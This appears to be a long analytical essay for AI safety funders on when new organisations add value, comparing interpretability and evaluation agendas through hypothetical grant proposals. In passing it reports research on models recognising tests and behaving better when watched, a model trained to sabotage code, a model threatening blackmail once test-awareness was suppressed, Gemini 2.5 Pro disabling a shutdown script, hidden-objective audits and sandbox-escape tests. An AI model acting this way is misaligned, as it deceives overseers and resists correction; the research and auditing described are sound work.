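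AI safety is short of people who can start and run organisations and projects. According to Kairos and Constellation, founders are among the hardest people to recruit, and advertisements for non-research jobs often draw hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements. In 2023, by contrast, Hobbhahn found plenty of good operations staff looking for work and stopped worrying about the shortage. Kairos and Constellation had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were advertising a programme to train people for these roles, but Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out.

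Existing organisations' demand for leaders weakens Hobbhahn's claim that new organisations have almost no downside for the field. A new group of five may employ four researchers who would otherwise have found no safety job, but it also takes a leader whom several existing groups would have liked to hire. If that leader could have managed ten researchers at one of those groups, starting the new group would leave fewer people working on safety. Starting it is the better choice if the leader would not have joined an existing group, or if that group could not have paid the extra researchers.

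### What the new organisations became

Existing groups have also grown more than the 2023 argument would suggest. Redwood Research, which was shrinking when Hobbhahn wrote, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces a large expansion at another research nonprofit. Apollo itself grew from eight people in May 2023 to about forty, according to Manifund. That is fast, but it would have about 250 people if it had grown tenfold every two years, the pace Hobbhahn wanted for the field. That pace requires growth of more than 200% a year, while Kidd estimates that the number of people doing safety research is growing by about 25% a year.

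Timaeus is the most striking success among the young groups. It pursued singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a network's structure changes during training and one of two young agendas that Hobbhahn had said he would fund with more than $500,000. In June 2026 its researchers joined members of UK AISI's alignment team to launch Resolution, initially called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

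Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* uses this grant to estimate the value of supporting Timaeus early. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The 20% is a guess, and the calculation measures fundraising rather than research. A large grant shows that a funder expects good research, but Resolution has had only a few months to produce any.

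Resolution's founders were already working on alignment, so its launch did not by itself add anyone to the field. Its researchers from UK AISI had run the Alignment Project, which the institute is unlikely to repeat in 2026. It is unclear whether their departure is one reason. Resolution hopes to make faster progress by bringing researchers from related areas into one well-paid team with plenty of computing power. Its net contribution depends on whether this works and on how many of its recruits come from outside the field.

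Other young groups started in different ways. Rob Long received $7,200 in 2023 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became a set of interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom worked on such tools as an independent researcher and now leads UK AISI's work on model transparency, without having needed to found a lasting organisation.

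Neuronpedia is evidence that a group can find its real purpose after it starts. Timaeus and Eleos both began with an unusual idea and somebody who knew the subject well, so they are weak evidence for starting without an agenda. Manifund chose these examples from its best grants while it was raising money, so they don't show how often new groups succeed. Some organisations have closed, including, according to Observer, the Meridian Institute, which held an AI safety fund that OpenAI's foundation supported in 2024. A fair test would record what happened to every group that started in 2023, including any that closed without an announcement.

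### What incubators have produced

Catalyze Impact's winter 2024–25 programme gives a less selective sample, because Catalyze Impact described all eleven participating organisations. Their choices partly support the worry about crowded subjects, since four of the eleven formed two pairs working on the same problem. Wiser Human and Luthien both worked on control, and Luthien said it was building on Redwood's research. Lyra Research and a company that had not yet announced its name both wanted to automate safety research with AI agents. However, the organisations in each pair planned to produce different things. Luthien, for example, wanted to turn control research into software that companies could use, which may add something even if the ideas are Redwood's.

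Other groups claimed to be filling a gap. Anchor Research planned to study how agents behave over days or weeks, and its founder had found very little work on this. TamperSec was developing a box that detects physical tampering with AI hardware, and described its field as largely unexplored. More Light wanted to protect employees who report wrongdoing at AI companies. The groups wrote these descriptions to attract donors, so a funder would need to test the claims. Most of the groups that named a sum sought between $50,000 and $1.5 million.

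Incubation has since become easier to find. Kidd lists half a dozen programmes and credits one, Halcyon Futures, with helping to launch groups that include Goodfire and Transluce. Constellation offers three to six founding teams six months of desk space in Berkeley, hiring help and introductions to funders, free of charge and without taking equity. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) began looking for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Its stated aim addresses the worry about crowded subjects more directly than a general incubator does, but its success will have to be judged by the projects it chooses.

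Kidd wants many more founders. Like Hobbhahn, he declares an interest, because he has founded organisations himself. The critic of his post agreed that more people should start organisations, but thought that encouragement alone would tend to lead young founders to build training environments and sell them to AI companies, which might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic expected many more within a year or two, because the business had only just become profitable. A funder can limit this risk by asking who will pay the new group in three years, because a group paid by AI companies may have to follow their priorities.

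In April 2026, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* still described a lack of organisations as part of what holds the field back. This is weaker independent support than it appears, because Kidd had suggested the advice page that the post announces. He also helped choose the first grant to Timaeus.

### When one provider is enough

Whether a second organisation is useful also depends on what it would provide. Services that people use together usually gain from having one main provider. If safety researchers split their discussions among five forums, readers of each forum would miss most of the posts on the others. A directory of organisations or a collection of incident reports is also more useful the more complete it is. Kairos and Constellation complain that employers find candidates through personal contacts and regularly miss good ones. One shared list of applicants would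 help more than several competing lists.

A sole provider's users have nowhere else to go, but the provider can reduce this danger by letting others build on its data. LessWrong, for example, lets other websites display its posts in their own way. A newcomer who wants to replace such a service should have a strong reason, because dividing the users can leave both services worse than the original.

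Research, mentoring and grantmaking benefit from having several providers. When only one group studies a problem, people may hesitate to criticise it, because the work would stop if the group lost its funding. With two groups, a funder can stop supporting the weaker one without abandoning the subject. A second group may also hold different views, or employ people who cannot move to the first group's country. In evaluation, having several providers also helps keep the evaluator independent of the company being tested. But each group needs enough people to discuss and check one another's work, so twenty people may work better in two groups than in ten.

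A second funder can correct the first one's mistakes. One researcher with an unusual agenda commented on Hobbhahn's post that the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected his application after about ten weeks without asking questions or giving feedback. He doubted that the fund had understood his idea. Manifund argues that many people would spend their first $100,000 of grants better than a professional would spend the last $100,000 of a large budget, because they know of different projects. Resolution plans to pass some of its grant to outside researchers, which would give them another place to apply, although the money would still come from Coefficient Giving.

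## Judging a proposed interpretability agenda

Interpretability already has rival groups at companies, nonprofits and universities, so a new group needs more justification than the general benefits of having a second provider. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind for a podcast, writes that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Those researchers disagree about what their work should produce, so a proposal that looks redundant to some may look essential to others.

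### What each line of work produces

The table divides interpretability research by intended result. The counts come from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety and cover the year to November 2025.

| Line of work | What it tries to produce | Outputs | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | A description of the circuits behind a behaviour, confirmed by interfering with them | 33 | 100–200 |
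| Sparse coding | A dictionary that splits a model's internal numbers into separate concepts | 44 | 50–100 |
| Probes | Detectors for a property such as deception | 11 | 50–100 |
| Steering | Changes to the internal numbers that shift behaviour | 15 | 20–100 |
| Data attribution | The training examples responsible for a behaviour | 12 | 30–60 |
| Model diffing | An account of what further training changed in a model | 9 | 10–30 |
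| Pragmatic interpretability | Solutions to particular safety problems, with whatever tool works | 3 | 30–60 |

Sparse coding has the most outputs of any line of work, and pragmatic work has only three. Reverse engineering has the most people, and pragmatic work has about as many as data attribution. The rankings differ partly because projects vary in size. A small team can write a paper about a new kind of dictionary, but one of the pragmatic outputs, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, has 35 authors. Another pragmatic output is a statement of strategy. A count of papers also misses pragmatic work that companies report only in system cards.

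The headcounts have problems too. The pragmatic entry lists the same names and 30 to 60 FTEs as an entry called "Other interpretability", which has 19 outputs, so the editors may have copied one from the other. The entries also share people, such as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who appears under both sparse coding and model diffing. The three outputs are therefore poor evidence that pragmatic work is a gap.

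Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most prominent groups, and both reported new interpretability results in July 2026. OpenAI has a team that trains models to have simple circuits. Outside those companies, Goodfire and Transluce build tools, and UK AISI and Resolution do interpretability research. An Oxford group published *Automated interp Research Agenda* in January 2026. Researchers also change employers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had at least six contributors from Apollo Research. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, had co-written Google DeepMind's strategy statement by the end of that year.

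### Sparse autoencoders

Most work on sparse coding uses sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal numbers, *x*, as a much longer list of features, *f*, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features, giving *x̂*. Training minimises

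‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers name a feature, such as "Arabic script", by reading the passages that activate it. They can also turn a feature up or down and see how the model's output changes.

Two groups published similar results with sparse autoencoders within about three weeks of each other. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and others released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained autoencoders on small open-weight models and found the features easier to interpret than those from older methods. In October Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a one-layer model and examined the features in much more detail, with human ratings as well as automated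 ones. Anthropic also found similar features in two separately trained models, and showed that a larger dictionary splits one broad feature into several narrower ones.

The second study was useful repetition, because Anthropic used its own code, a different model and a different part of the network. But both teams judged success mainly by whether the features made sense to a reader, and neither showed that the method beat simpler tools on a safety problem. Their agreement was good evidence that the features existed, but it did little to show that anyone needed them.

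Later tests of usefulness went less well. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and describes the results in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this turned out to be mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark from Stanford, found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering, and that prompting the model steered it best. The Oxford agenda adds that some features don't correspond to anything people can interpret and act on.

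DeepMind's team cites an exception, a study in which sparse autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, although they did worse when the data were only in English. Sparse autoencoders have also helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as a feature that is active when a model knows facts about the person or place in a sentence. Turning it up or down made the model invent answers or claim ignorance. The team concluded that the method is good for open-ended discovery, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples and train a probe. It thought sparse autoencoders had some use, but gave them lower priority because it thought the field was investing too much in them.

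For the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team mostly improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. It now says it learned little in that time, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. This delay matters for judging redundancy because many groups made progress on the same measure, so their papers could all agree and still leave that question open.

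### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, but by late 2025 it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed that researchers instead start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then choose a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards solving it. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. The team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea shows promise.

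Its main example, which Nanda (2025) also used in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The vector might also have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour. DeepMind's team thinks this unlikely but says researchers need to check for it.

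Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

These cases show that simple tools can beat complicated ones on current problems. They give weaker support to the team's advice about what the next researcher should work on. The team calls pragmatic work the most neglected and tractable part of interpretability, but admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. Its impression is that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven research. The survey's counts cannot settle this, for the reasons given above.

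### The case for ambitious work

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days, in a personal capacity, with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress on ambitious interpretability. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

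The comparison unfairly favours the new method, because Gao's team trains new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the method can be extended to existing models. He also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding. This leaves plenty of room for progress, but the field is still far from its goal.

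A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable, because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a more modest version faces obstacles such as self-repair, where other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, making the results misleading. Another commenter defended ambitious work by describing how pragmatic work can fail. If developers train a model until a detector stops finding deception, the model may learn to hide it. A deeper understanding might show developers how to correct the cause.

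Others objected to the reasoning behind the change. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers who demand a theory of change in advance will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. By contrast, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability called the disappointing outcome foreseeable and blamed a culture of hero worship for the field's long attachment to the approach. Goodfire still maintains in *On optimism for interpretability* that engineers can make the most advanced systems understandable, though its business depends on that being true.

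The two camps disagree less about which research should exist than these exchanges suggest. Gao agrees that research needs good feedback, and DeepMind's team wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several. They disagree about whether tools that nobody fully understands will keep working on later models, and whether there is time to develop better ones. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years, and expects them to resemble today's, should lean towards pragmatic work.

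### What Anthropic's 2026 work adds

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a question from neuroscience. People can report only a small part of what their brains process, and the Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether language models have a similar division. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. If *h* stands for the model's internal numbers, the tool calculates for each layer *ℓ*

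*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*)

This matrix gives the average effect of a small change at one position in the text on the final layer at the same position or any later one. The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts so that the result would reflect a general tendency rather than the peculiarities of one context. Multiplying the model's current activations by the matrix and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

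The words often named intermediate steps that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing the most active ones left its writing fluent but reduced its multi-step reasoning performance almost to zero.

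Anthropic also tried the tool on safety problems. For a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the tool's list included "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests. In a staged scenario designed to tempt a model to blackmail an executive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but the list included "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed patterns associated with such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

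Nanda assessed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and two students reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's open-weight model, with only 25 short prompts. Anthropic had invited the commentary and shared a draft, but the replication is good evidence because it came from a rival company and used a different model. Nanda was less convinced by the blackmail experiment, because suppressing words about tests also changes what the model can write. He expects the J-lens to be about as useful as sparse autoencoders, mainly for suggesting explanations that investigators must check. He also wants more data on how often it raises false alarms.

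The study strengthens the case for curiosity-driven research, since a broad question about how models work led to a tool that auditors can use with few resources, without anyone starting from a proxy task. It gives much less support to complete reverse engineering because, as Nanda points out, the J-lens shows which concepts a model is using but little about how the model computes them. The method is also fairly simple, which fits the pragmatists' advice.

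### Two proposals

Suppose two five-person groups, which we'll call Larch and Maple, each ask for a year's funding in October 2026. Larch wants to train sparse autoencoders on a recent open-weight model and publish the features. Maple wants to compare existing tools on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have particular objectives. Because the researchers know those objectives, they can score each tool.

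The work most similar to Larch's is easy to find. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, in 2024. It announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, three weeks after explaining why it had given the method lower priority. Other groups have released sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama models. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on open-weight models. Sparse autoencoders cost more to train than the J-lens. Nanda expects them to capture more of a model's important concepts, but also more unimportant ones.

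Maple also closely resembles existing work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who had not been told the goal tried to find it. DeepMind's team admired the study but noted that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could solve part of the problem. *AuditBench* (2026), which is even more similar to Maple, gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and 56 models with planted behaviours. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only question the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with sparse autoencoders and with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state in sentences. The J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders overall, but poorly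 on some behaviours.

Maple's founders would have wrongly seen a gap if they had relied on the survey alone, because *AuditBench* and the J-lens both appeared after the survey closed. The grid compares each proposal with its nearest neighbour.

| | Larch (proposal) | Gemma Scope 2 | Maple (proposal) | *AuditBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Nobody has a dictionary of this model's concepts | Same, for Gemma models | Auditors do not know which tools to trust | Same |
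| Method | Train sparse autoencoders | Same | Try each tool on models with and without planted objectives | Try sets of tools on models with planted behaviours |
| Access | One open-weight model | Google's own models, which anyone can download | Open-weight models | Open-weight models |
| Output | Public set of features | Same | Success and false-alarm rates for each tool | Success rate for each set of tools |
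| User | "Researchers" | Researchers | Teams that audit models before release | People who develop auditing tools |
| Date | October 2027 | December 2025 | October 2027 | Early 2026 |
| What the proposal would add | One more model | – | Newer tools and false alarms | – |

Larch differs from its neighbour only in the model it uses. Maple's original plan would largely repeat *AuditBench*, but the grid shows two ways to change it. Maple could include newer tools, such as the J-lens, and could measure false alarms by giving investigators some unmodified models without telling them which ones. The rest of this comparison assumes Maple makes both changes.

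Staff numbers barely separate the proposals. With the survey's range of 50 to 100 FTEs for sparse coding, five more people add between 0.049 and 0.095 on the logarithmic formula, or 0.072 on average. With 30 to 60 for pragmatic work, they add 0.117 on average. Maple's 0.117 is only about 1.6 times Larch's 0.072, and that difference is much too small to rely on when one of the ranges may be a copying error. The six criteria give a clearer result. The percentages are guesses of the kind a funder might write down.

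| Criterion | Larch | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| The result matters | Doubtful, because no decision depends on it | Yes, because companies already use such tools in audits |
| Others will not produce it in time | 40% likely | 50% likely |
| Its assumptions differ from those of existing work | No; it needs the features to be useful, like all work on sparse coding | Partly; it tests the tools, but assumes that planted objectives resemble real ones |
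| The team has access or skill that others lack | No; the method is standard and the model is public | Possibly, if it has people who can plant objectives that are hard to find |
| A named user would act on the result | 10% likely | 40% likely |
| A stated finding would end the project | Features do no better than probes or the J-lens on two chosen tasks after three months | In a pilot, each tool's rank depends mostly on which objective the team planted |

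Suppose Larch has a 90% chance of finishing on time, since the method is familiar, and Maple a 70% chance. The chance that each group produces something new that a user acts on is then

- for Larch, 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 4%
- for Maple, 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 14%

The calculation slightly undervalues Maple, because an independent comparison would still be a useful check if another group published first, whereas a second dictionary for the same model rarely would be. Neither figure is reduced to account for the work the ten recruits would otherwise do.

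A funder should turn Larch down as it stands. Its five people could investigate a specific safety problem using the features DeepMind has already released, which would save them most of a year. The verdict would change if a safety team could name a problem on Larch's chosen model that probes, steering and the J-lens had all failed to solve, and would use Larch's features to work on it. If that raised the chance of a user acting from 10% to 40%, Larch would do about as well as Maple. It would not be enough that nobody has trained autoencoders on the model, since that will be true of almost every new model for a few weeks.

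Maple deserves money for a pilot, provided that its founders first ask the *AuditBench* team what it plans to do next. The most likely reason to reverse this verdict is that success on planted objectives may not carry over to real cases. Nanda warns that training a model to misbehave can disturb its internals, for instance by making them represent the subject of that training whatever the user asks. A tool could then find the planted objective easily and still miss one that had developed during ordinary training. If the tools that do best on planted objectives do no better than the rest on real cases, auditors should ignore Maple's ranking, and the money would be better spent on more realistic test models. Maple can check this early by adding a few unplanted cases whose cause researchers have confirmed, as DeepMind's team did with Gemini's resistance to shutdown. There are few such cases,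 and Maple would need to find some in models whose internals it can read.

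## Judging a proposed evaluation agenda

Evaluations have an advantage over Larch's dictionary of features because companies and governments already look at test results before a model's release. That demand has drawn in many groups. Arb Research's 2025 survey lists 183 papers in twelve categories of evaluation, including 57 on red-teaming, though some papers may appear twice. The experts in the IAPS survey still placed several kinds of test among the most promising work.

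Evaluation involves four jobs: building tests, running them, checking other people's tests, and auditing the companies that develop the models, so a group can be redundant in one job and badly needed in another. None of the survey's twelve categories is for checking tests or auditing companies.

### Who does each job

Anyone who builds a test has to choose tasks, decide what counts as success and write software that presents the tasks to a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, built the best-known set of tasks, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete. Anthropic recently released Siren, which tests whether AI agents can or will try to escape from 26 sandboxes (closed computing environments), as thezvi reported in the newsletter issue *AI #196*. UK AISI developed Inspect, free software that many evaluators use to run their tests.

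AI companies test their own models, and outsiders sometimes test them before release too. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report from 2025, describes how UK AISI and Apollo Research took part in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, according to its *November 2025 progress report*. The British and American government institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the American institute had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular tests the security of companies' models under contract. Concordia, a newer outside tester, has evaluated the safety of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*.

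Fewer groups check tests that others have built. OpenAI audited two widely used coding benchmarks in 2026 and found many faulty problems in both. Stewart (2026) announced a benchmark auditing initiative at Epoch AI in the October *Epoch Brief*. By late November, Epoch AI had published reviews that found severe issues in some common benchmarks, according to thezvi.

An auditor examines the model and also the company's safeguards, records and claims about risk. METR does most of the publicly reported audits. It has tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, as thezvi reported in *AI #192*, and has spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic.

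| Job | Product | Who does it | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Tasks, scoring rules and software | METR, UK AISI, company teams, universities | Useful but not essential |
| Running tests | A model's scores | Company teams, METR, Apollo Research, UK AISI, its US counterpart, Irregular | Company teams have it; outsiders need an agreement or a contract |
| Checking tests | Corrections to a test or to conclusions from it | Epoch AI, OpenAI, independent analysts | Seldom needed |
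| Auditing developers | A judgement of a company's safeguards and risk claims | Mainly METR | Needed, along with internal records |

Outsiders with access have different rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Since October, six of its employees have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

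Governments can lose their access too. thezvi's *AI #190* reports that UK AISI regained lost access in October, while its US counterpart was moving to the White House. A newcomer whose plan depends on unreleased models should therefore ask what happens if the company withdraws access.

### Where capacity is short

The clearest shortage is of long tasks. METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

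*P*(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h* to estimate it well.

METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for most of 2026. Only 5 of those 228 tasks take people that long. Suppose that *β* is 1 and all five take exactly 16 hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on about 71% of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon on about 83%. That is 3.6 expected successes against 4.2, so METR couldn't tell the two models apart. The shorter tasks would help even less, because both models would complete nearly all of them.

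This problem affected an estimate in February. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR had just increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its revised set (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

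The figure of five tasks no longer describes METR's work. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The shortage is therefore easing, but estimated human times are weaker evidence than measured ones.

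Every time horizon depends on estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, in which a task's time was normally the average for the people who succeeded, or a rough estimate when nobody did. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If abler people attempted the harder tasks, the growth rate might change as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

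Good tests are also scarce, despite the number of benchmarks. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. AI does not yet fill this gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. By contrast, ErnestScribbler had AI write practically all the code for the reanalysis. A founder can therefore expect AI to increase competition in checking and rerunning tests sooner than in designing them.

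Few people run tests and audits from outside the AI companies. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may measure a new model late or not at all. Its November update had 11 contributors, so a team of six inside Anthropic is large by METR's standards but small compared with Anthropic itself. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says he thinks six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells AI security services, which gives him a reason to want more outside checking, but his comparison with banking seems fair. Large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners who can draw on decades of earlier work.

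### What makes a second evaluator independent

A second evaluator's result is a useful check only if it would not repeat the first evaluator's mistakes. That depends on whether the two evaluators have separate tools, funding and access.

Evaluators increasingly share tools. In January METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with UK AISI's Inspect. More people look for bugs in a widely used program, but any bug they miss could now affect both organisations' results. After the move, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed somewhat. It had also revised the tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from the software. A second evaluator could find out by comparing Inspect with its own software, as Hazel could do with Elm's.

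Shared data cause the same problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This usefully corrects METR's method, but neither Fithian nor ErnestScribbler collected new human times, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from METR. Finding METR's trend in all three sources is therefore not independent confirmation, because they all use the same measurements.

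Funding matters because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and so does a second evaluator with the same client. Having separate clients does not solve the problem if they all hire the same contractor. In 2026, Meta and Google each had an incident while testing their models, and the contractor Irregular was involved in both, though this doesn't show that Irregular was at fault or that its tests were worse than others. A weakness in one contractor's procedures could affect both companies, so nobody should count their tests as two independent checks. A newcomer that hired the same contractor would add a third report with any weakness the first two shared.

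Access affects what an evaluator can find and what others can verify. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News adds that METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

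After an 11-week investigation, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

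The investigation was still valuable. Anthropic had stated in August that its models were not yet producing two years' progress in one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought the models had already reached that point. A company's own team might have been slower to publish that disagreement. A second group could test METR's judgement if it saw the same records and reached its own conclusion before reading METR's. If it saw only the public version, it would have little to add.

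Evaluators have started to set rules for their independence, access and transparency, such as the AEF-1 standard covered in METR's November 2025 report. A funder could start with AEF-1, then ask a new evaluator to list its software, data, contractors and sources of income alongside those of the most similar existing evaluator.

### How pledges and laws change demand

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised something similar. METR's arrangement at Anthropic followed in October. By early December OpenAI had agreed to allow what thezvi calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators", which doesn't specify how much the evaluators will see.

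These pledges create much more demand for people who can spend months inside a company interpreting its records than for people who write benchmarks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. If each took in a six-person team, the size of METR's, they would need 36 people, about 6% of the technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count. Only some of those researchers have the right experience, and many work for these companies. If existing evaluators fill the teams, fewer people will be left to build and run tests. A new auditing group therefore adds most if it recruits from other professions, such as banking supervision or security auditing.

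The laws in Illinois and California make demand for audits more dependable, because a company can drop a voluntary pledge more easily than it can ignore a legal duty. But a company that only wants to comply may choose the cheapest qualified auditor. Before relying on either law, a founder should check when its duties begin, which companies it covers, who may conduct the audit and who will read the result. Demand may change again, since Amodei has published a second essay on what AI legislation should include.

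### Three proposals

Suppose three five-person groups, Oak, Pine and Willow, apply for a year's funding at the end of 2026. Oak wants to write another benchmark for dangerous capabilities, with 500 questions about biological and cyber attacks. Pine wants to build 20 multi-day software tasks and measure how long people take to complete them. Willow wants to rerun published evaluations and report whether the results hold.

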